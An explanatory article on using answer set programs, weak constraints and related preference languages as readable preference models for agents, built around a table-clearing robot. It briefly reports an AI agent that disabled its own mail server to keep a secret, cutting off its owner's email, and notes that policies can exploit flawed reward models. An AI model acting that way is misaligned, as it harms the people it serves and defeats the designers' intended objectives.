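# Logic programs and background knowledge as readable preference models for agents

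## What are a preference model and a logic program?

A preference model determines which of two outcomes, plans or behaviours is better. In artificial intelligence it is usually a function that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions, can also serve as a preference model. Its rules can refer to things that people have words for, such as a broken cup. The hope is that people can read preferences written this way before an agent acts on them.

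An agent, in this field, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Take a household robot that has to clear a table. It can work fast, finish in two minutes and break a cup, or it can work carefully, take six minutes and break nothing. The robot's policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which it picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning the robot arrives at its policy by trial and error: it acts, receives a scalar reward (a single number for a state, action or outcome) and adjusts the policy so that the total grows. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that total as

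$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for clearing the table and subtracts 1 point per minute and 5 per broken cup. With $\gamma$ at 1, working fast takes 2 minutes and breaks one cup, so it earns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 points. Working carefully takes 6 minutes and breaks nothing, so it earns 10 − 6 = 4, and training pushes the robot towards care. If the penalty for a broken cup were 3 points, working fast would win, 5 to 4. Anyone can check this because the designer wrote down the point values, which nobody does in most current systems.

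### Reward models fitted to comparisons

A price list is hard to write for qualities like helpfulness or tact. People find it much easier to look at two results and pick one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping language models, relies on this: annotators compare pairs of outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the chosen output higher. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective for such networks comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a person picks A over B:

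$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the careful robot scores 4 and the fast one 3, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training runs this calculation in reverse, adjusting the scores until they make people's answers as probable as possible. If 73 people in 100 chose the careful robot, the gap ends up at about 1.

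The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 104 and 103 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 4 and 3, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw output as an absolute utility.

A reward model is hard to read mainly because of how it computes its score. Engineers often build one, as Liu and colleagues describe, by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that produces a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum, $r = \eta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and a response, and $\eta$ holds the weights. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. No entry has a label like "broken cup", so someone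 who read every weight would learn almost nothing about what the model favours and would have to test it on examples.

The training data often do not show why one answer was preferred either. Liu and colleagues print one comparison from a public dataset, PRISM, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and advises the user to check a recent source. It is more accurate, but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the comparison does not show which of these qualities led to the preference. A reward model trained on such comparisons can therefore come to favour longer or politer answers whatever their content, a bias that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) aims to measure.

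Pooling hides something too. If half the annotators care only about cups and the other half only about minutes, their votes split evenly, the fitted gap is zero, and the model describes an indifference that not one of them feels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point: a score fitted to many people's comparisons reflects a particular way of aggregating them, and is no neutral "human preference". (A logic program fitted to the same pooled votes would inherit this problem. Being readable does not cure it.)

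### A logic program, line by line

The robot's situation fits in a few lines. The notation below is the computer-readable form of ASP-Core-2, the standard language that Calimeri, Faber and colleagues define in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019) for answer set programming, the branch of logic programming that matters most here. Facts come first:

```
on_table(cup).
on_table(spoon).
fragile(cup).
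```

Each line states that something holds and ends with a full stop. `on_table` and `fragile` are predicates, that is, named properties or relations, and `cup` and `spoon` are the objects they apply to. Next comes a rule:

```
broken(X) :- on_table(X), fragile(X), fast.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". A word that starts with a capital letter is a variable, so X can stand for any object. The rule means that X is broken if X is on the table, X is fragile and the robot works fast. The first two conditions hold for the cup. The rule never applies to the spoon, because no line states or implies `fragile(spoon)`.

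```
careful :- not fast.
```

The program treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so `not fast` holds when every attempt to derive `fast` fails. Nobody has to state that the robot is not working fast. The program currently has no way to derive `fast`, so it derives `careful`. If we add the fact `fast.`, it no longer derives `careful` and derives `broken(cup)` instead. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise cannot cancel an old conclusion, but this happens constantly in everyday reasoning. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) gives the example of a person who is happy when it is sunny and not a weekday. If we learn that today is a weekday, we have to withdraw the conclusion that the person is happy.

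So far the robot has no options. A choice rule supplies them:

```
{ fast }.
```

This means that `fast` may or may not hold. The program now has two consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Both contain the three facts, to which one adds `fast` and `broken(cup)` and the other adds only `careful`. Each answer set is one way the evening could go. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) works through a program with the same structure, in which a choice rule also produces two answer sets.

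Two further combinations look possible on paper: working fast and breaking nothing, or working carefully and breaking the cup anyway. The definition of an answer set excludes both. Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, explains it as a test that a guess has to pass:

1. Guess a complete set of things that hold.
2. Use the guess to settle every `not`. If the guess contains `fast`, delete any rule that requires `not fast`; if it does not, strike the words `not fast` from the rule and keep the rest. (A choice rule turns into a plain fact if the guess contains its atom, and drops out otherwise.)
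3. Derive everything that the remaining rules force, and nothing more.
4. If the result equals the guess, the guess is an answer set.

If we guess that the robot works fast and nothing breaks, the guess fails because the remaining rules force `broken(cup)`, which it left out. A guess that the robot works carefully and the cup breaks also fails, because no rule produces the breakage. The philosopher Kit Fine, who arrived at the same definition independently in the late 1980s, called the first kind of failure a "glut" and the second a "gap". Everything that holds in an answer set is derived from the rules, which is a large part of the case for calling such programs readable.

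One more kind of line forbids things. A hard constraint is a rule with nothing to the left of the sign:

```
:- broken(X).
```

It removes every answer set in which something is broken, and here only the careful one remains. Programmers in this field usually write rules that generate the candidates and then rules that remove the bad ones, a method that *A Glimpse of Answer Set Programming* calls "generate-and-test". But hard constraints allow no exceptions. Suppose guests are at the door and the designer also adds `:- careful.` No answer set is left, and the solver, the software that computes answer sets, reports that the problem has no solution instead of returning the least bad option.

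Without the constraints, the program lists both evenings but doesn't rank them. Weak constraints produce a ranking by adding a penalty to each option that violates them, whereas a hard constraint would rule that option out.

### Learning rules from examples

People can write all these lines by hand or generate some of them with inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that outputs a logic program. An ILP system takes background knowledge (facts and rules supplied beforehand), positive examples that the learned program should imply, and negative examples that it should not. It also needs limits on the kinds of rules it may consider, because there are otherwise infinitely many possible programs.

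In the small task with which Cropper and Dumančić introduce the subject, the background knowledge records that Alice and Bob are lego builders, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Alice is happy (the positive example) and the other three are not. A rule that makes all lego builders happy would wrongly include Bob, and one that makes everybody who enjoys lego happy would wrongly include Claire. The system returns the combination:

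```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

Given background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, the system searches for a program $H$ that, together with $B$, implies every member of $E^+$ and no member of $E^-$. Real data contain errors, so many systems instead search for a program that implies as many positive examples and as few negative examples as possible.

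Most early ILP systems learned programs in Prolog, the oldest widely used logic programming language. ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda present in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), learns answer set programs, and its examples are therefore partial descriptions of whole answer sets. In one demonstration it sees two tosses of three coins. The first coin lands on heads both times, and the other two land once on each side. From this ILASP learns two rules, that a coin shows heads if it does not show tails and tails if it does not show heads. The rules cover all three coins, including the first, whose tails nobody has seen. Given either toss alone it would have learned no general rule at all, because it looks for the shortest program that fits, and a bare list of the three results is shorter. If the first coin really cannot land on tails, a negative example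 stating so makes ILASP add one line, `heads(c1).`

ILASP also accepts examples in which one outcome is preferred to another, and these are what it needs to learn preferences.

### Where these programs came from

Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built the first Prolog system in Marseille in 1972, to process natural language. In an early test of what such programs could express, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned much of the 1981 Act into rules that stay close to its wording. Under these rules, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect to a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. The rules leave phrases like "good character" undefined, and a simple way to handle these is for the program to answer that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Michael Gelfond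 and Vladimir Lifschitz published their definition of answer sets, which they called "stable models", in 1988. Stephen Muggleton founded inductive logic programming (ILP) as a field in 1991, and in 1997 a group of researchers used an answer set solver to generate plans. Work on preferences developed over the same period. At first it often meant ranking the rules themselves, so that the higher-ranked of two conflicting rules prevailed. By 2002 there were enough rival definitions for Eiter, in *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming*, to implement several of them side by side. Brewka, Niemela and Truszczynski (2008), in *Preferences and Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, separate preferences built into the rules from preferences stated independently over the results. A program that ranks outcomes for an agent uses preferences over results.

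### Planning, training and explaining

The same text can relate to the robot it describes in quite different ways, and mixing these up causes a good deal of confusion.

The robot may use the program to plan. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli translate a planning problem into rules so that each answer set is one plan that reaches the goal, then use stated preferences to choose among the plans. A trip with three legs and ten means of transport for each leg, for example, has 1,000 possible plans. Son and Pontelli separate goals from preferences because a plan must meet the goal but need not satisfy the preferences. A traveller who prefers taxis would still drive to the airport if no taxi were available, but would have no valid plan if a taxi were required.

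The program may instead supply the training signal by judging the robot's attempts during reinforcement learning, after which a neural network chooses the robot's actions. Reading the program then shows what the designers rewarded, but not necessarily what the network learned from those rewards. Liu and colleagues caution that a policy trained against an imperfect reward model may exploit the model's weaknesses.

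The program may also be an explanation that somebody fits to a finished network, to describe in rules what the network already does. *RewardExplainer* (2026) attempts something similar in ordinary language. It prompts a language model to propose why a reward model preferred one response to another, "not which response is actually better". Possible reasons include unnecessary length and a confident tone. Such an explanation can be wrong without affecting how the network behaves.

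Deleting the line about broken cups would have a different effect under each of these relations. A robot that plans with the program would behave differently the next time it cleared a table. If the program only supplied the training signal, the robot's behavior would stay the same until someone trained it again. If the program was an explanation, the robot would still treat cups the same way, but a reader would know less about its behavior.

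## How does a logic program rank outcomes?

Weak constraints rank answer sets by adding up penalties. In the ASP-Core-2 standard, Calimeri and colleagues give them this form:

$$:\sim\ b_1, \ldots, b_n.\ [w@l,\ t_1, \ldots, t_m]$$

The conditions $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ are the same kind as in an ordinary rule. When they all hold, the answer set receives a penalty of $w$ at priority level $l$, which defaults to 0. The terms $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ determine which violations count separately. A negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus.

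Suppose that clearing the table carefully now takes the robot nine minutes instead of six. At the earlier prices (10 points for the job, minus 5 per cup and 1 per minute) the fast plan would win, 3 points to 1. A designer who thinks that no saving of time justifies a broken cup can write this instead:

```
minutes(2) :- fast.
minutes(9) :- careful.
:~ broken(X). [1@2, X]
:~ minutes(M). [M@1]
```

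The third line charges 1 at level 2 for each broken object, and the fourth charges 1 at level 1 for each minute. For every answer set $A$, the solver collects the bracketed tuples whose conditions hold in $A$, a set we can call $\mathrm{weak}(A)$, and adds up the weights at each level:

$$\mathrm{cost}_l(A) = \sum_{(w@l,\,t_1,\ldots,t_m)\,\in\,\mathrm{weak}(A)} w$$

An answer set $A$ dominates an answer set $B$ if $\mathrm{cost}_l(A) < \mathrm{cost}_l(B)$ at some level $l$ and their costs are equal at every level above $l$. An answer set is optimal if no other answer set dominates it.

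The fast plan's penalties are (1, 2) and the careful plan's are (0, 9), with level 2 listed first. The careful plan has the lower penalty at level 2, so it dominates regardless of the minutes. Minutes would matter only if both plans broke the same number of cups. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

Under this definition, any two answer sets can be compared. Either one dominates the other, or they tie because their costs are equal at every level. If a program has any answer sets, at least one of them is optimal. If the robot's constraints had been weak instead of hard, it would still have had a plan when guests were at the door. *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, which describes an early solver, generalises previous work by letting a weak constraint have both a level and a weight.

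### What the terms count

The terms at the end of the bracket look like bookkeeping, but they can change the preference completely. Because $\mathrm{weak}(A)$ is a set, identical tuples count only once. Law, Russo and Broda (2015), in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, show the effect with a timetable that has two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. They penalise the condition `assign(D, S)`, which means that slot S on day D is taken, with three different brackets:

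| Bracket | What the penalty counts |
|---|---|
| `[1@1]` | whether any slot is taken at all |
| `[1@1, D]` | the number of days with a taken slot |
| `[1@1, D, S]` | the number of taken slots |

The same thing can happen to the robot if the designer forgets the X inside the brackets and writes `:~ broken(X). [1@2]`. Breaking twenty cups then carries the same penalty as breaking one. Once a single cup is bound to break, the robot has no reason to protect the rest, and it still has a reason to hurry because minutes are penalized at level 1.

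Identical tuples from different lines also count only once. If the designer adds `:~ scratched(X). [1@2, X]`, a cup that is both scratched and broken produces the same tuple twice but receives a penalty of 1, not 2. Adding a distinguishing word to one of the brackets, as in `[1@2, scratch, X]`, makes the penalties count separately.

The weight alone can mislead too. One of Law and colleagues' constraints penalises an academic's timetable for having several interviews on the same day:

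```
:~ assign(D,S1), assign(D,S2), neq(S1,S2). [1@1,D,S1,S2]
```

The weight is 1, but each pair of interviews on the same day counts in both orders, so two interviews on a day give a penalty of 2, and three give a penalty of 6. A reader has to work through the variables to see that the penalty grows faster than the number of interviews.

### When can the levels become one number?

Reinforcement learning maximises a single total, so training a policy on such a ranking raises the question of whether its levels can be combined into a weighted sum. Suppose each broken cup adds a penalty of $W$ and each minute adds 1. The fast plan then has a total penalty of $W + 2$ and the careful plan has 9, so the careful plan is better only if $W$ is greater than 7, and the plans tie if $W$ is 7.

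If no plan can take more than $T$ minutes, a weight of $T + 1$ reproduces the strict ranking exactly, because each cup saved lowers the total penalty by $T + 1$ and two plans can differ by at most $T$ minutes. If time has no limit, no fixed weight works. With $W = 1000$, the fast plan has a total penalty of 1,002, so it beats a careful plan that takes 1,003 minutes. Under strict levels, the careful plan would win however long it took.

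In practice, plan length usually has a limit. The planning programs of Son and Pontelli, for instance, require one. But the weight that preserves the ranking depends on that limit, so raising the limit can change the robot's preferences even if no line about preferences is edited. Suppose an engineer allows plans of up to 60 minutes, sets $W$ to 61, and later raises the limit to 600 minutes without changing $W$. A careful plan of 70 minutes now loses to the fast one, 70 to 63.

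The weights grow quickly when there are many levels. Son and Pontelli rank $k$ desires, each of which a plan either satisfies or does not, and give the desire in position $r$ a weight of $2^{k-r}$. Four desires get the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. A plan that satisfies only the most important desire scores 8 and beats a plan that satisfies the other three, which scores 7. This works for any number of desires because each power of two exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. It also requires each desire to contribute at most its own weight, whereas a quantity measured in minutes can contribute more.

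A formula other than a weighted sum can get around the missing limit. If a plan breaks $b$ cups and takes $m$ minutes, let its cost be

$$b + \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The fraction always stays below 1, so the minutes can never outweigh a cup. The fast plan has a penalty of about 1.67 and the careful one 0.9. This single number ranks all such outcomes exactly as the two levels do, however long the plans take. It is still a poor substitute for the two levels because it barely changes between 99 and 100 minutes, which matters once outcomes are uncertain.

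Strict levels may not express what the designer wants. They would have a robot spend a day to save a cup, which few people would choose. A weight of 100 instead sets an exchange rate of one cup for 100 minutes, which a reader can dispute. Levels are easier to read, but they express a far more extreme preference, which seems better suited to preventing injuries than to protecting cups.

### Plans with uncertain results

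So far each plan has had one certain result. A new, brisk plan takes two minutes and breaks the cup one time in a hundred, so its expected result is 0.01 broken cups and 2 minutes. If the robot applies strict levels to expected values, the careful plan wins, because 0 is less than 0.01. It would win even if the brisk plan's chance of breaking the cup were one in a billion. Almost anything a robot does near a cup carries some tiny risk, so the time taken would hardly ever affect the choice.

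With $W = 100$, the brisk plan has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 100 + 2 = 3$, which is lower than the careful plan's 9. With any weight between 7 and 700, the robot refuses to break the cup for certain but accepts a 1% risk of breaking it. The formula with the fraction agrees with the strict levels about every sure outcome, but it also favours the brisk plan, with an expected cost of 0.68 against 0.9. Two designers can therefore rank all the sure outcomes identically and still disagree about the gamble, because weak constraints rank only sure outcomes and somebody has to add a rule for risk.

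If nobody does, the solver's behaviour is worse than a compromise. The simplest way to represent luck in the program is a choice rule that lets the cup either break or stay intact. The brisk plan then has two answer sets, with costs (1, 2) and (0, 2). The second is optimal, so the solver returns it and the robot works briskly, as if it could choose whether the cup breaks. The robot would do the same even if the cup broke 99 times in 100, because the program contains no probabilities.

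Brewka, in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction*, describes this reliance on the best answer set as "wishful thinking". His remedy is to mark which facts the agent decides and which the world decides, and then to choose a rule for comparing decisions. He uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has put five good eggs into an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the omelette, break it into a cup first (and have to wash the cup), or throw it away. Brewka suggests penalties of 1 for washing the cup, 5 for an omelette of only five eggs and 50 for no omelette:

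| Decision | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the omelette | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Into a cup first | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Cooks with the same preferences can make different choices. An optimist, who looks only at the best case, breaks the egg straight into the omelette. A pessimist throws it away, and a cook who goes by the average uses the cup.

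The average in the table treats fresh and rotten as equally likely. If the egg is rotten with probability $p$, the expected penalties are $50p$, $1 + 5p$ and 5. Putting the egg straight into the omelette is best when $p$ is below 1/45, and throwing it away is best when $p$ is above 4/5. Brewka's programs cannot supply $p$, because they either leave a state of the world out as negligible or treat it as plausible, with no degrees in between. His earlier examples, such as choosing a menu, avoid the problem because the cook controls everything that affects the outcome.

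### Ordered disjunction

The penalties in the omelette example are an afterthought. Brewka first states the cook's preferences without any numbers, using a connective written ×:

```
not_wash × wash
six_eggs × five_eggs × no_omelette
```

A rule with the head `A × B` means that A should hold if possible, and otherwise B. An answer set satisfies such a rule to degree 1 if it contains the first option, to degree 2 if the best option it contains is the second, and so on. If the rule's conditions do not hold, the degree is also 1. The comparison of two answer sets starts with the rules each satisfies to degree 1. If one answer set satisfies all the rules the other does at that degree, plus at least one more, it is better. If both satisfy the same rules, the comparison moves to degree 2. If each satisfies a rule at that degree that the other does not, the answer sets are incomparable.

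This comparison leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, which can seem strange. A perfect omelette with a cup to wash satisfies the egg rule to degree 1 and the washing rule to degree 2. A ruined omelette with nothing to wash satisfies the washing rule to degree 1 and the egg rule to degree 3. Neither collection of degree-1 rules includes the other, so the program does not prefer the perfect omelette. Brewka chose this as more cautious than adding up the degrees, which would assume that one step down in washing-up is as bad as one step down in eggs. He concedes that his comparison misses some intuitive judgements.

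The connective is useful because one short rule both creates the options and ranks them, and the ranking can depend on circumstances. In another of his examples, a person prefers the cinema to the beach unless it is hot, in which case they prefer the beach. Summer days count as hot unless there is information to the contrary, and rain rules out the beach. Given only that it is summer, the program ranks going to the beach first. If rain is added to the input, the best remaining option is the cinema. Weak constraints can encode the same preferences, but the programmer has to write the options and penalties separately and choose the numbers for the penalties.

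Charalambidis, Rondogiannis and Troumpoukis (2021), in *A Logical Characterization of the Preferred Models of Logic Programs*, point out two cases in which the degrees give the wrong result. In one, a buyer prefers a Mercedes to a BMW and, if it is a Mercedes, prefers a petrol model to a diesel. No petrol Mercedes is available. The diesel Mercedes satisfies the engine rule only to degree 2, while the BMW satisfies it to degree 1 because the rule doesn't apply to BMWs. The two cars come out incomparable, although the buyer stated a preference for the Mercedes.

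In another example, a traveller prefers three-star hotels to two-star ones and also wants to be within walking distance of a conference. The only three-star hotel is too far to walk and the only two-star hotel is close, so the two are incomparable. Adding four stars to the top of the traveller's list changes how these hotels rank, even though the funding rules exclude four-star hotels. The three-star hotel drops to degree 2 on stars and no longer meets a first choice on either criterion, so the two-star hotel wins because it still meets the first choice on distance.

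Comparing the answer sets rule by rule would fix the hotel case but leave the two cars incomparable. Charalambidis and colleagues add a truth value for "impossible to make true" and prefer answer sets in which as few things as possible have that value (again by inclusion). The Mercedes then wins, and the hotels remain incomparable whether or not the list includes four stars. In both cases, each line of the program is easy to understand, but the ranking the lines jointly produce can still surprise the person who wrote them.

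### Orders that the user defines

Weak constraints and ordered disjunction each come with a fixed method of comparison. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming*, present a system called asprin in which the user chooses the method or writes a new one. The robot's preferences could look like this:

```
#preference(cups, less(weight)){ 1,X :: broken(X) : fragile(X) }.
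#preference(time, less(weight)){ 2 :: fast; 9 :: careful }.
#preference(all, pareto){ **cups; **time }.
#optimize(all).
```

The first two statements each define a ranking by total weight. The `pareto` statement combines them: one plan is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both cups and time. The fast plan, at (1, 2), and the careful plan, at (0, 9), are now incomparable, and both are optimal. Replacing the third line with

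```
#preference(all, lexico){ 2 :: **cups; 1 :: **time }.
```

brings back the strict levels, and the careful plan wins again.

A small improvement to one plan breaks a tie, but it can leave two incomparable plans incomparable. With $W = 7$, the robot's two plans tie at 9, so shortening the careful plan by a minute makes it the winner. Under `pareto`, the plans remain incomparable when the careful plan is shortened from nine minutes to eight, because the fast plan still takes less time and the careful plan still saves the cup. No scalar reward can represent incomparability, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

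Another method, `subset`, compares which things are broken, not how many. A plan that breaks only a cup is better than one that breaks the same cup and a plate. The first plan is incomparable with one that breaks a plate and a bowl, although counting would favour the first. This suits a designer who does not know whether a cup is worth more than a bowl and does not want to build a guess into the program.

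Users can add their own method by writing rules that derive `better` when one answer set is better than another. `subset` needs only one rule, which requires that everything on the list that holds in the better answer set also holds in the worse one, and that something on the list holds only in the worse one. The comparison must form a preorder, which means that every outcome is at least as good as itself, and that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Two outcomes need not be comparable. Brewka and colleagues show that the system can reproduce weak constraints and several older preference languages. They also warn that the system relies on the user's rules being correct.

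A partial order shows what the designer has and has not decided, but the robot still has to choose one plan. If a user asks asprin for a single plan, it returns whichever optimal plan its search reaches, so the choice between speed and the cup may depend on the solver's settings. A reader can tell from the four lines above that both plans are acceptable, but not which one the robot will carry out.

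### Preferences over whole courses of action

The rankings above look at what a plan adds up to. Some preferences concern when things happen. In the language of Son and Pontelli, a plan is a sequence $s_0 a_1 s_1 \ldots a_n s_n$ of states and actions, and a desire is a formula that the sequence satisfies or fails. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the formulas can use these operators:

- **goal**(φ): φ holds in the final state.
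- **always**(φ): φ holds at every point.
- **eventually**(φ): φ holds at some point.
- **next**(φ): φ holds one step later.
- **until**(φ, ψ): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it.

If the desire is for a cup to be whole, a robot that breaks the cup and replaces it before the owners come home satisfies the desire under **goal** but not under **always**. With **until**, the designer can ask the robot to move slowly until the glasses are off the table, after which it may hurry. Son and Pontelli similarly distinguish wanting never to call a taxi from wanting there never to be a taxi outside the house. A taxi that arrives uncalled violates only the second desire.

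Such desires can also make plans longer. A student who has to be at school and would like to have coffee on arrival gets a plan with a detour to the coffee shop.

A programmer could express all this with weak constraints by defining the right predicates over time. Son and Pontelli's translation does something close to that, turning each operator into one or two rules. The main benefit of the operators is that people can write and read one word instead of a set of rules about time steps.

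In this language, a plan either satisfies a desire or fails it. The desire "always take the cheapest transport available" fails whether the traveller takes one taxi or three, so it cannot distinguish between those two plans. Weak constraints would distinguish them by counting the taxis.

Desires can be ranked or combined as equals. For example, `cost ◁ time` describes a traveller who puts cost first. If cost and time matter equally, walking all the way and taking a taxi all the way are incomparable. Walking to the coffee shop and then taking a taxi is worse than walking all the way, because the mixed plan is neither the cheapest at every step nor the fastest at every step.

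To compute a best plan, however, Son and Pontelli convert every preference into a number and have the solver maximise it. They prove that the highest-scoring plan is always a most preferred one, but note that the method can miss other most preferred plans. Suppose a traveller ranks comfort above safety, ranks cost above time, and gives the two rankings equal standing. Within each ranking the weights are 2 and 1. A plan that is comfortable and safe but slow and expensive scores 3. A plan that is cheap but slow, uncomfortable and unsafe scores 2. The two plans are incomparable under the traveller's preferences, but the solver will always return the comfortable one because its score is higher.

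### What it costs to find the best answer set

Even without preferences, finding an answer set can be hard. For ordinary programs, whose rules have at most one conclusion each, deciding whether any answer set exists is NP-complete, which means that a solver can check a proposed answer set quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Weights add a moderate amount of work. The solver can pick a total, check whether any answer set has a lower one, and halve the remaining range with each check, so the number of checks stays manageable.

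An arbitrary order may not provide a total to halve, so asprin finds any answer set, searches for a better one, and repeats until there is none. In the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the program, though Brewka and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. They also prove that some questions about the optimal answer sets are as hard as problems believed to lie outside NP. One is whether any of the best plans breaks a cup, which someone who wants to know what an agent might do would naturally ask. It is this hard because the solver has to find a plan that breaks a cup and also show that no other plan is better.

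In tests on 193 optimisation problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each, the standard solver clingo averaged 130 seconds and ran out of time on 6 problems, while asprin averaged 190 seconds and ran out of time on 11. The comparison favours clingo somewhat, because Brewka and colleagues selected problems that clingo could solve within 300 seconds. On the timetabling problems, asprin spent 11% of its time solving and most of the rest rewriting its comparison rules for each new candidate. According to Brewka and colleagues, a later method that translates asprin's preferences back into weak constraints or search hints closes the gap.

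An agent can also rank its plans before it starts to act. In *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers consider agents that respond to an event with the first suitable plan on a list. They use answer set programming to work out what each plan would lead to in each situation, then sort the list by the agent's preferences. These preferences hold only "all else being equal", so an agent that prefers victory to defeat need not choose victory when the outcomes also differ in other ways. The agent still reacts as quickly as before, but the sorted list no longer contains the preferences that produced it, so a reader has to find them in the original version.

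Leaving outcomes incomparable can also save time. Brewka and colleagues split the objective of each of 193 problems into 16 parts. The solver asprin ran out of time on 38 problems when the parts had equal priority and on 100 when they were strictly ordered. Every plan that is optimal under the strict order is also optimal under equal priority, which usually makes many other plans optimal too, so the solver has more plans at which it can stop.

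## What does background knowledge add, and what happens when it is wrong?

A preference rule means only what its predicates mean, and background knowledge supplies those meanings. The robot's program has so far charged for every broken object. Suppose the designer decides that only things belonging to somebody should count, since nobody minds about a cracked yoghurt pot, and writes this:

```
resident(ana).
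resident(ben).
belongs_to(cup, gus).
owned(X) :- belongs_to(X, P), resident(P).
:~ broken(X), owned(X). [1@2, X]
:~ minutes(M). [M@1]
```

The last two lines state the preferences, which are first to avoid breaking owned things and then to save time. The fourth line counts only residents' belongings as owned, but the cup belongs to Gus, a dinner guest. For the fast plan, the program therefore derives `broken(cup)` but not `owned(cup)`, so the penalties are (0, 2), with level 2 listed first. The careful plan has penalties of (0, 9). Since the plans tie on owned things, the robot chooses the one that takes fewer minutes and breaks the guest's cup.

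If the designer deletes `resident(P)` from the definition, the fast plan gets (1, 2) and the careful plan stays at (0, 9), so the careful plan wins even though neither preference rule has changed. Making the breakage rule stricter instead would not have helped, because even a weight of 1,000 has no effect on a penalty that never applies.

Testing can easily miss the fault. If one of Ana's plates is on the table with the guest's cup and the fast plan would break both, that plan's penalties are (1, 2). The robot therefore works carefully, and the cup survives because of the plate. The fault shows only on an evening when everything fragile belongs to guests. To find out what the robot will protect, a reader has to look up `owned`, then `belongs_to` and `resident`, and then find out who enters those facts.

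### Exceptions, effects and vocabulary

Background knowledge also states what normally holds and what the exceptions are. The robot might have this default:

```
fragile(X) :- glass(X), not tempered(X).
```

Every exception takes something out of the robot's care. A wrong fact, `tempered(cup)`, would do the same damage as the narrow definition of `owned`.

A planning program also needs rules that predict what actions do, including what they leave alone:

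```
at(X,L,T+1) :- carry(X,L,T).
moved(X,T)  :- carry(X,L,T).
at(X,L,T+1) :- at(X,L,T), step(T), not moved(X,T).
```

If the robot carries an object to a place, the object is there one step later. Any object it does not carry stays where it is. Without this second rule, the program would have no location for any object the robot had not just moved. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) gives similar rules for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a disk stays on its peg until somebody moves it.

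Indirect effects are harder to cover. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a monkey holding a banana, where every action that moves the monkey also moves the banana. Suppose the robot can pull off the tablecloth in one minute and no rule connects the cloth to the cup standing on it. The program then concludes that the cup stays in place, unbroken. Pulling the cloth has penalties of (0, 1) and ranks ahead of both other plans. The solver returns the plan with the lowest penalties it can find, so omitting a rule that would account for some harm can easily change which plan it returns.

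Agents without explicit rules make similar mistakes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that disabled its own mail server to protect someone's secret, overlooking that its owner would lose email too. The paper compares this to early rule-based systems, which needed a great many rules about what each action does and does not change.

Finally, background knowledge limits which rules a system can learn. If `belongs_to` is not among the predicates a learner may use, no number of examples will teach it to respect ownership. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) had a system learn how to build towers of simulated blocks. They chose the predicates for each definition by hand. The system learned which material belongs at which height, then what counts as a tower, then where towers may stand, and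 each definition could use the earlier ones. No training example showed a wooden block at the fourth level, so Borys and Stepanova added a rule that wood belongs there. Together with the learned definition of a tower, this rule let the robot plan towers of four blocks. An error in such a rule would also affect the definitions and plans that depend on it.

### What the program does not know

In logic programming, `not` relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever a program cannot derive as false. This assumption suits a railway timetable, where an unlisted train does not run, better than it suits a kitchen.

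*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) shows a handwritten program that answers questions about pictures, such as "Is the frisbee yellow?" One rule answers "yes" if the facts about the picture include the colour. Another answers "no" whenever the program cannot derive "yes". If nobody recorded the frisbee's colour, the program answers "no" and not "unknown".

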